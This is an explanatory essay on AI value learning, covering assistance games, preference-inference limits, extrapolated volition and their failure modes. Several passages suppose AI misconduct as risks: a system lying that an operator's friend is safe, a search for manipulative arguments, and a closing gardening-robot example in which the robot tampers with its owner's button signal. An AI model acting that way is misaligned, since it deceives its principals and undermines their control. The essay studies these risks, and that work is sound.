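Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is choosing as if she were alone, and that initially considers all values of θ equally likely, sees the two paperclips and infers that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It therefore makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. But if both players treat one of each as a sign that she values the two about equally, she can make one of each and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.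 Counting both outputs, making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The human teaches and the robot learns because they share a payoff, so nobody had to program either behavior. The robot has reason to keep learning from her only while it is uncertain about θ.

Solving such a game is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ, rather than the whole history. Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes computing the optimal strategies as intractable in general. The paper identifies a class of games in which the right signal reveals the human's goal in a single step, and it reports a test of the method on a simple block-building task.

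### Scaling up to ten to the power of 400 goals

Most early experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 and each position can hold one of ten block types, which allows more than 10^400 goals. An action earns one point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses one if it takes it further away.

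A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, nearly all of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose an action.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human. It built about 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human assistant 4.0. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would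 break the rest.

This is good evidence that a large number of possible goals does not by itself make assistance games unworkable. It is much weaker evidence about values. Each participant had a definite goal on the screen, and during training the researchers used the correct blueprint for every house to score the assistant and teach it to guess, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for what people want from life.

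*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the framework to language-model assistants that can ask questions. It represents the user's intent in ordinary language. To make the test more realistic, it gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it interacts with. But as of early 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues knew of no proposal that addressed all of the value learning problem Soares described.

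### The friend in hiding

Soares objects that existing versions of IRL miss part of what people want, because preferences are not always about what a person observes. In his example, the operator's friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe.

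If she trusts the report, she gets the same good news either way, and her life is also better in the second case. A system that rates her observations would therefore abandon the friend, which would horrify most people who knew the facts.

An assistance game defines reward over states of the world, so it can assign a low reward to states in which the friend is abandoned. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game so that both players observe the current state at every step. The operator in Soares's example can't see where her friend is, so their definition doesn't cover her situation.

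Her later behaviour doesn't help the system either, because she will be just as relieved and grateful in both cases as long as she believes the report. The relevant evidence comes from earlier, when she asked for a safe place and not for reassurance, or from how she has reacted to other comforting lies. The extraction rule has to identify that her relief was about her friend, which requires a model of what she believes as well as what she does.

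Designers might not have to write such a rule by hand. Soares suggests a "doubly indirect" variant, in which a hand-coded system learns from labelled data how to interpret an operator. People could label "she wants her friend to be safe" as a good reading of the request and "she wants to hear that her friend is safe" as a bad one. The system would then apply what it had learned to new operators and requests.

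This adds a level above M, and the labels could again fit several rules that give different answers for the next person. Soares therefore expects the variant to depend heavily on corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, and on the system's ability to act cautiously when unsure.

### Behaviour alone does not determine preferences

Any extraction rule faces a more basic obstacle. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that a system could have a complete description of everything a person would ever do and still be unable to determine what she wants.

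They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is the result of applying one to the other:

π = p(R)

The system can observe π, but it has to infer both p and R. Suppose Nora always takes the cake when a waiter offers her cake or fruit. Each of the following pairs of p and R predicts this choice.

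| Reading of Nora | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Her planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are |
| Tempted | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward unless something sweet is in front of her |

The first three are what Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate pairs, and each can be extended to cover Nora's whole life. The fully rational reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so by definition she never makes a mistake. The anti-rational reading reverses the sign of those rewards and has her always choose the worst option. On the indifferent reading, she wants nothing and her planner just lists what she does.

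A system that accepted the fully rational reading would keep bringing Nora cake. On the indifferent reading, it could do anything to her, since no outcome would be better than another. The anti-rational reading is the most alarming, because when Nora jumped out of the way of a car, the system would conclude that she would have been better off being hit.

She can't correct the system by talking to it, because talking is behaviour too. If she says she wishes she had taken the fruit, the rational reading is that she is rewarded for saying so, the anti-rational reading is that the remark is another mistake, and the indifferent reading is that it is just a sound she makes. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the system already knows her full policy, including everything she would say, so more observation would add no information.

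The short proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour π whatever reward function it receives. Such a planner exists for any π. With this planner, every reward function R fits the behaviour, so the behaviour rules out none of them. Therefore, whatever policy the system adopts, some reward function fits Nora's behaviour and makes that policy's loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause under any reward function.

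### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. But this preference doesn't count against the theory that Nora always does the opposite of what she wants, at least if "simplest" means having the shortest program.

Let K again stand for Kolmogorov complexity. If a pair (p, R) fits Nora's behaviour, a program can obtain her policy by applying p to R, which takes only a few extra instructions. So

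K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

But a program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few extra instructions. For the fully rational pair, it only has to give a reward of 1 to each action in π and add a planner that picks the highest reward. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

A degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than any other pair that fits, including the correct one. The negative of a sensible pair is also about as short as the pair itself, because negating it only adds two minus signs to the program.

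Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible pair is usually much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of Nora's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Suppose her policy takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate pair adds 100, and a sensible pair adds 10,000. A system that halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit would give the degenerate pair 2^9900 times the probability of the sensible one, and no observation could change this ratio, because both pairs make the same predictions.

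The size of that gap is invented, and the claim that it is large rests on argument rather than proof. The evidence comes from psychology. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would have to include how far off each price was. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even with the order of a researcher's questions. This suggests that a sensible pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

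Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could build a language in which the sensible account of Nora is a single character. But to design that language, they would already need to know which account was sensible.

### What modest assumptions can do

People do infer what others want, and often agree about it. Since the result applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour, such as ideas about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They see "no reason for despair" and hope that, given a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, a system could infer the rest from enough data.

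Some assumptions greatly narrow the range of rewards that fit a person's choices. If Nora is noisily rational with β = 1 and takes the cake 80% of the time, her reward for cake must exceed her reward for fruit by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Adding the same amount to both rewards wouldn't change her choices, so her choices don't determine the rewards' overall level. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showed that a system can identify the reward exactly if it is also given a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For instance, if the system were told that eating fruit was worth exactly zero to Nora, it could infer that cake was worth about 1.39.

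The assumed level of consistency can also be wrong without changing the ranking of outcomes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the relation is

learned reward = (actual consistency / assumed consistency) × true reward

If Nora is twice as consistent as the system assumes, the system learns rewards that are twice their true size but still ranks cake above fruit by the right proportion. The error matters when the system weighs her wishes against somebody else's, because her rewards would count double.

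Under the same relation, a person who reliably chose the worst option would have negative consistency, and the system would learn all her rewards with the wrong sign. Designers rule out this anti-rational reading by assuming that people tend towards what they want, a modest claim that hardly anyone would dispute.

But it doesn't distinguish the rational Nora from the tempted one. Both tend towards what they want, and they differ only when there is cake on the table. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so a mistake she makes every day counts as a strong preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the general problem that when people don't decide in the way a method assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the one they have. This error may not be visible in the output.

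So the reply succeeds against the absurd readings, but telling a person's weaknesses from her wishes is harder. In a meta solution, M therefore has to include substantive claims about human error. The designers can try to learn some of these claims from data, for example by asking people when they think others are being irrational, but they must first assume that the answers mean what they appear to mean.

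Another response is to stop inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to help people reach situations where they have many choices. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the person. This avoids guessing the person's goal, but the designers have decided for everyone that having more options is good, which makes the approach closer to hardcoding a goal. It would also serve some people badly, such as a gambler who wants the casino to refuse him entry.

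### When the model of the person is wrong

A system can be misled if it wrongly assumes that people act as good teachers. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) considers a robot that sees someone walk along a pavement and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. A "literal" person who doesn't mind the grass being walked on is equally likely to take either route, whereas a "pedagogic" person who doesn't mind always walks on the grass, to show that it is allowed.

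Suppose the robot starts at 50-50 on whether grass is forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes she is literal, its probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If the robot assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain. That certainty is unjustified if she was just walking to work.

Milli and Dragan proved that, under fairly weak conditions, assuming that a teacher is acting literally is never worse than assuming that a literal person is teaching. They tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, some of which lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points.

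The robot that expected teaching did worse when people weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those people. In simulation, that mismatch cut the robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have been higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

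Improving a model's predictions won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with nine demonstrations in which one model gives the demonstrations four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). The first model is better at predicting demonstrations whose purpose is obvious under either model, but does worse on the ambiguous ones, which are those the system needs help with.

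These results count against relying on the kind of signalling in the paperclip example, because signals give the robot reliable extra information only if people signal in the way it expects. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are still right that a robot that expects only efficient behaviour can't distinguish goals that look the same while someone is pursuing them.

Newer evidence comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared eight models of human builders in Minecraft and trained an assistant with each. The two models that assumed rational or noisily rational behaviour finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. These two models predicted real players' moves badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players. Those models predicted moves slightly less well than pure imitation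 did, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about judging a model by its predictions. Most of the comparison used simulated humans, so it shows which assistants cope with a variety of human models more than which ones suit real people.

In the friend example, the operator lacks a fact that the system has, but a system can also misjudge someone because its own records are incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor whose choice can look like a mistake because the records omit something she could see at the time. A standard method may then learn a misleading reward, and the system may wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about her patient. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her actions appear optimal.

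### Right 99% of the time

Teitelman's program had a very narrow model of its users. According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, he wrote it to fix his own typing errors, and it often miscorrected other people's. He later added a version to the command interpreter used at the Xerox PARC research centre. A colleague there typed "delete *$" to delete his editor's backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. The program found no such files, reported that it was treating the command as "delete *", and began to delete everything on the disk. The colleague stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

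The program had told him its interpretation but hadn't waited for an answer. A better model of the user would make such accidents rarer, but it would also make people less inclined to check. Arbital calls the result the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the system is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user is no longer alert. The user might skip the check altogether when the system is right only 99% of the time rather than 99.999999%.

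Someone who gives a 99% reliable system 100 independent orders has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no mistakes. She could reasonably feel that checking was a waste of time. Over 10,000 orders, though, the system would make about 100 mistakes. A 99.999999% reliable system would make about one mistake in every hundred million orders.

A more reliable system can therefore produce worse results. Suppose a system misreads 10% of its orders and its wary user catches 99% of the errors, so one error gets through per 1,000 orders. If a better system misreads 1% but its relaxed user catches half of the errors, five get through. This hardly matters for a word processor, but one missed error in a system that proposes cancer treatments could kill a patient, and one in a more powerful system could do far more damage.

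Designers can try to keep people alert. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies annotators paid to verify an AI's output, and uses audits and bonuses to motivate them to keep checking. The scheme depends on a model of how annotators respond to effort and money. If that model is wrong, the bonus or audit rate may be poorly chosen, but the annotators still have an incentive to check, and the method still did better than ones that ignored their incentives.

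The designers of a do-what-I-mean system could similarly show the operator some deliberately flawed plans to see whether she notices the flaws. This would test her attention to flaws that the designers had thought of. It would be less useful for testing whether she catches mistakes that come from the system's wrong model of what she wants, because the designers would need to know what she wants to plant such a mistake.

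## Extrapolating what people would want

A do-what-I-mean system needs an operator who knows what she means. Soares thinks this design may be enough for a concrete order, such as to cure cancer and then wait for instructions, but not for an order to do what she would want if she knew more and had longer to think.

The system could start with its model of the operator's present mind, add the facts she lacks, let the modelled operator consider more arguments, and work out what she would then want. The result is her extrapolated volition.

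Philosophers had similar ideas long before anyone applied them to machines. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls justified moral principles by reflective equilibrium, the point at which someone's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict.

According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want for her as she actually is. For example, a version of her who had tasted every wine might want a rare burgundy for herself, but might prefer that her actual self, who can't tell it from a cheap one, have the money instead. After arguing against simple goals, Muehlhauser and Helm recommend "ideal preference" theories of value as a promising basis for machine ethics.

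The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that nobody could be such an adviser. To judge both a monk's life and a gambler's life from the inside, a person would need incompatible temperaments. If she changed enough to appreciate both, it is unclear why the person she used to be should still defer to her opinion.

A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses another objection, the philosopher David Sobel's point that a perfect adviser might recommend death because it expects the original person to find her life unbearable once she saw how inferior it was. The commenter suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see her as misinformed rather than hopeless. This restriction keeps the adviser recognisable but limits how much it can correct.

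### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence act on the extrapolated wishes of humanity where those wishes agree. It introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

Knowing this doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could tell Fred, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Yudkowsky argues only that someone who hands over box A and sees no problem hasn't helped.

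For harder questions, the system needs a rule that takes facts about Fred and returns his volition. Yudkowsky calls this rule the "dynamic", and it does the work of M. It extrapolates people in four directions:

- **They know more.** Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **They think faster**, which also covers thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks would find a simpler plan after another week's thought.
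- **They are more like the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include the murder.
- **They have grown up further together.** The system models people influencing one another, because nobody's values develop in a padded cell.

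Arbital's later account lists three directions for extrapolating what an individual would want: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing themselves better, with some added self-control. It acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

Yudkowsky also names three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* means that the system can't predict the result, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that the wish contradicts itself, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would accept a short-distance extrapolation as soon as she heard it, accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

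### One well, one field and three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a well and an empty field. All three want to keep using the well, because the nearest spring is half an hour's walk away. The system has tested the water and found arsenic. Ana wants to plant an orchard in the field, Ben wants a football pitch and Chloe wants to leave it wild, and years of further thought wouldn't change their minds.

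Yudkowsky requires strong agreement between clear, predictable wishes, without strong disagreement on the other side. He also wants it to be easier to block an action than to start one. He gives no formula, but a toy rule can have these properties. It rates each person's extrapolated support for a proposal from −10 to 10, counts opposition double, and has the system act only if the total is above 10:

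score = total support − 2 × total opposition

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the well | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 |
| Plant an orchard | 6 | −4 | −3 | 6 − 14 = −8 |
| Lay out a pitch | −3 | 7 | −3 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
| Protect the field as wild land | −2 | −2 | 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

The system would close the well, although all three currently want it open, and leave them to argue about the field. Even leaving the field to them isn't perfectly neutral, because it stays wild while they argue, which suits Chloe.

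In this case the system could tell them about the arsenic. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to run other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this limit to a very powerful machine. If Fred silenced its warnings and ordered it to grant a disastrous wish, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between obeying and murder.

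Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Under the toy rule, 60 people with a support of 1 each would lose to 10 people with an opposition of 8 each, by 60 to 160.

Objections also lose less weight than requests do as people's wishes are extrapolated further. Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. Yudkowsky wouldn't have the system fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he would have it stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they already have.

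Arbital predicts that humanity will resemble the three neighbours. Nearly everyone would agree that an AI shouldn't turn them into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with the toppings. According to Arbital, if the calculation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the method of extrapolation would be suspect. In Yudkowsky's original proposal, a young system that finds too much spread and muddle leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

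A single person's preferences can be incoherent too. Arbital's example is someone choosing a pizza topping who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences, but there are still obvious ways for the system to help her. It could offer all three toppings at once, predict what she would say after learning that her preferences are circular, or let her choose and check that the pizza isn't poisonous.

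### Agreeing on a method

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, Tarleton (2010) recommends building an AI that discovers what goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have. He thinks that trying to program in a particular moral theory instead would run into many philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties.

Programmers who install an extrapolation of people's values have to defend their account of reflection, instead of defending a moral theory such as utilitarianism against everyone who rejects it. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both accept the same account because each expects reflection to support their own theory.

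Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. One believes it is 9.1 × 10^−28 grams and the other 9.1 × 10^−34. Each would object to building the other's figure into an AI, and neither wants the compromise of 9.1 × 10^−31. They could still agree to have the AI work out the mass by sound statistical reasoning.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, but Alice and Bob might still disagree after unlimited reflection, as Arbital admits. Arbital then argues from fairness. While nobody knows the results of the extrapolation, Alice can't easily persuade third parties to follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, so including everyone is an obvious thing to agree on. Agreement is therefore easier to reach before anyone sees the results.

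Yudkowsky supports the method by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. They would refuse to install liberal values, but they might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes, because they would want an atheist programmer to do the same. The argument works only on people who already suspect that they could be badly mistaken.

He also intends the extrapolation to correct its own design. Once it works well enough to answer complicated questions, the system would work out what program humanity wants to run, which might not be CEV. He had proposed that the strength of agreement determine how much the system may do, but he changed the design within two days because he worried that a rule demanding compromise would be almost impossible to remove if removing it also required compromise.

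### Christiano's attempt to write the rule down

CEV describes an extrapolation but doesn't specify precisely how to do it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

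The proposal uses the virtual human already described. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises how the definition reaches a utility function, and the steps are roughly these:

1. Define H as the mathematical model that detailed data about one person's brain pick out.
2. Define an environment E in which H can spend centuries reflecting on what is good, with the help of a vast amount of computing power.
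3. Define U as the utility function that H finally gives as its answer.
4. Have the AI choose actions that it expects to score highly under U.

In symbols,

U = Output(H, E)

Nobody has to run this computation to define U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count those primes, but n is still a definite number. Mathematicians can estimate it, because the number of primes below x is close to x / ln x, with an error of about one part in 10^30 for an x of this size.

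An AI would have to estimate U in a similar way. It might be unable to predict how H would rank two kinds of music but be confident that H would not endorse killing everyone for their atoms. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines utility as how good its author would judge a world to be after idealised reflection. It argues that people could also leave an AI to work out how to reason about the consequences of actions.

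Mathematicians have a theorem about how primes thin out, but there is none about where a person's moral thinking would end up after five hundred years. An AI might become powerful long before it could reliably infer what such an abstract definition implies, and it would then be pursuing a goal it could do little more than guess at.

The definition of H also suffers from inductive ambiguity, because many programs could reproduce the recorded data but behave differently outside the situations in which researchers recorded it. The conditions in E, centuries alone with a huge computer, are very different from those of any recording session. More data would narrow the choice of programs, but nobody can record a real person in conditions like those of E.

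Even an accurate H might go mad, lose interest, or adopt a strange doctrine with nobody there to object. The designers could give H colleagues, let it copy itself, or let it restart from an earlier point, but they would have to judge in advance which arrangements produce wisdom. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* quotes a saying that philosophy is "a game with a goal but no rules". Christiano's proposal specifies H and its environment, but leaves H to work out how to do philosophy.

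A less obvious objection is that H might reason about the AI that will use its answer. If H can predict the AI's behaviour, and the AI can predict how H would respond to it, the AI might have a reason to act in ways that lead H to write an easy goal. The AI can't change H's program, which the designers fixed beforehand, but they would still have to show that the AI can't influence H's answer through H's predictions.

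The proposal also gives one person enormous power. H could decide to consult everyone else, but only if that person's reflection leads to that decision. Yudkowsky's proposal includes everyone from the start, but it therefore has to specify how to combine their wishes.

### Whether reflection leads anywhere in particular

A person's conclusions may depend on the order in which she encounters ideas. A student might end up devout if she spends a year in a monastery and then a year in a physics department, but an atheist if she does them in the reverse order. A system that extrapolates what she would want has to choose an order, average over many orders, or report that she has no single extrapolated volition.

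Yudkowsky expects a large population to be more predictable than an individual. The system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition, without knowing which ones. If eight billion people each had an independent 80% chance of accepting it, the total would almost certainly be within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 80%. But people argue, follow leaders and join movements, so their changes of mind are not independent, and an early accident could move a billion of them the same way.

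Rough predictions also reduce the risk of creating conscious models. Yudkowsky worries that forbidding such models could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting.

A deeper objection is that choosing how to idealise someone is already a value judgement. Fred can learn from correct information which box holds the diamond, but not how to weigh loyalty against honesty, or whether to trust his feelings more when he is calm than when he is moved. A designer who has Fred reflect calmly, consistently and impartially has favoured some parts of Fred over others.

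She could avoid imposing her own standard by using Fred's, but Fred may have conflicting or mistaken views about how he should reflect. He may also have a cruel desire and a wish to be rid of it. A system that always follows the wish to be rid of it ranks desires about desires above ordinary ones, and Fred may never have agreed to that ranking.

Asking which method Fred would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help, because the system already needs a method to find out. His approval of the method afterwards isn't enough either, because a brainwashed man may sincerely approve of his brainwashing.

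A system needs some starting account of wisdom before it can find out what a wiser Fred would mean by "wise". Yudkowsky's partial answer to this circularity is to start with what Fred would mean by the word if he knew more and thought faster, then use that improved definition in the next round. "Knew more" is less contestable than "were wiser", but "thought faster" raises a problem, because there are many ways to enlarge a mind and they may lead to different values.

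The stronger reply is that designers may not need a unique answer. Dozens of reasonable ways to idealise Fred might give different answers about art, population size and the value of solitude, but all rule out torturing him. The system could act only on the conclusions they share, much as it closed the well and left the field alone. This protects people from clear disasters but gives little guidance about what to do with a whole future, and epistemic deference doesn't provide that guidance either.

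### Persuasive arguments and valid ones

Simulating years of reflection would take a lot of computation, so a system might instead search for moral arguments that would bring its operators to a settled view. Soares warns that a powerful search for arguments that people approve of afterwards might find ones that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns.

In everyday life, an argument that convinces intelligent sceptics is often valid. Suppose a careful reader accepts 90% of the valid arguments she meets and 1% of the invalid ones. If she meets equal numbers of each, about 99% of the arguments that convince her are valid. But if a search through everything anyone could say to her turned up 10,000 invalid arguments for every valid one, fewer than 1% of the convincing ones would be valid, even though she would be no more gullible. A search for the *most* convincing argument could do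 worse, because it would favour the arguments that best exploit her weaknesses.

Designers could restrict the search to valid arguments, but they would need to define validity for moral arguments, which is close to what they hoped the extrapolation would supply. Asking the operator could correct the system's mistake about smiling animatronics, but it can't teach the system which arguments are valid, because she will label an invalid argument valid if it is persuasive enough.

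Soares sees the same problem in asking a superintelligence to settle a philosophical question. If asked for a paper on consciousness that readers would find extremely persuasive, or that would make them feel they had fully understood the subject, it might write a paper that has that effect but is wrong.

Before seeing any arguments, the operator could reduce the risk of manipulation by ruling out kinds of influence she doesn't want, such as exhaustion, flattery or threats. Separate reviewers could also each check one step of an argument without seeing its conclusion. But these precautions address tricks people already know about, and a superintelligent search might find others. A slow simulation of ordinary reflection would avoid that search but not the whole problem, because people also convince one another of false things.

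### Who chooses, and who counts

Yudkowsky concedes that programmers still choose the starting rule: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Different starting rules might lead to different final rules, each acceptable by its own standards. He would accept any final rule that produced a good place to live, which is reasonable only if the programmers can recognise a bad starting rule before it is too late.

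He starts from a collective extrapolation partly because a collective process could still decide to give each individual her own wish, whereas a system built to grant individual wishes could never become collective. He tests the individual approach on the example of a six-month-old, who has no wish to become an adult. A system that extrapolated only her mind might turn her into something very strange, over her parents' protests.

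Arbital's proposal would extrapolate what every living human would want, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead because living people could decide on reflection to protect or include them. Including animals from the start might also give power to extrapolated minds with alarming preferences. Arbital also argues that "everyone alive" is a simple line that people could agree on. A commenter there doubts this, since rich people might want votes in proportion to their present influence and others might want to include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

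A fair vote could still produce a terrible result. In Yudkowsky's example, 80% of people are selfish even after extrapolation. They vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this doesn't hurt the voters themselves. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting rule because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He would instead consider a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the system off.

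A judge who looks at the outcome will also be tempted to interfere, and may be shocked by real progress, as many Americans of 1800 would have been by the America of 2000. If a judge rejects the outcome, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts with different starting rules. Choosing one of three outcomes amounts to about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

Arbital later suggested a different check, in which the system uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject everyone's CEV as a whole. If the CEV is rejected, the system extrapolates everyone's wishes again but discards whatever parts would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If that version also fails the check, the system shuts down. This limits what contributors can do, though it still gives them a veto that nobody else has.

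Bargaining rules can go wrong as badly as votes. In a "parliamentary" model devised by Bostrom, representatives of different views bargain, and each can spend its limited influence on the issues it cares about most. A small minority that cared deeply about animals could then protect them from an indifferent majority. But if bargaining fails in the original version, a randomly chosen representative becomes dictator, and Thomas Cederborg noticed what this does when a few people sincerely want others to suffer. Let a good future be worth 1 to everyone else, nothing at all be worth 0 and hell be worth −100. If 1% of the representatives would create hell, the others can expect

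0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from a breakdown in the bargaining. Since that is worse than getting nothing, the 1% can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell.

### Why not to build it first

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's argument in a note he added to Arbital's article in 2023. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, and conceded that this might include himself. He added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" to attempt anyway, even with a long time to deliberate. In 2004, CEV had been his plan for the superintelligence his institute hoped to build.

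Arbital's article had already advised against CEV for a first system. The AI would pursue an open-ended mission on its own judgement, which makes errors harder to contain than in a system that carries out limited tasks. Its goal would refer back to itself, since people's extrapolated wishes include wishes about how to extrapolate them. Even phrases such as "know more" are so complicated that designers would probably have to teach the system their meaning. CEV would then run on top of a do-what-I-mean system, which would run on top of a system that learns goals, and a fault in either could corrupt the extrapolation.

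Arbital proposes first building an AI for limited tasks and using it to remove the immediate danger posed by other AI projects. A project's members could agree in advance to attempt CEV with their second AI. Success with the first AI would give the people in charge far more power to break that agreement, so Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances beforehand.

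## When the system can influence the people it learns from

Unlike a system with a hardcoded goal, a system that learns its goal from people can change that goal by influencing the signals they give. It may score higher by doing this than by doing what they ask.

Arbital's page on meta-rules describes the simplest case, in which a system's goal is U0 if a later signal reads 0 and U1 if it reads 1. Suppose a gardening robot's owner will send this signal at noon by pressing a button, 0 for a lawn or 1 for vegetables. A lawn is easy to lay, so the robot can achieve 10 units of U0 but only 4 of U1. The robot knows the owner will press 1. It can force the signal to read 0 by rewiring the button or persuading her to press 0, but doing so would lose it 1 unit.

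- If it leaves the signal alone, its goal becomes U1 and it scores 4.
- If it forces the signal, its goal becomes U0 and it scores 10 − 1 = 9.

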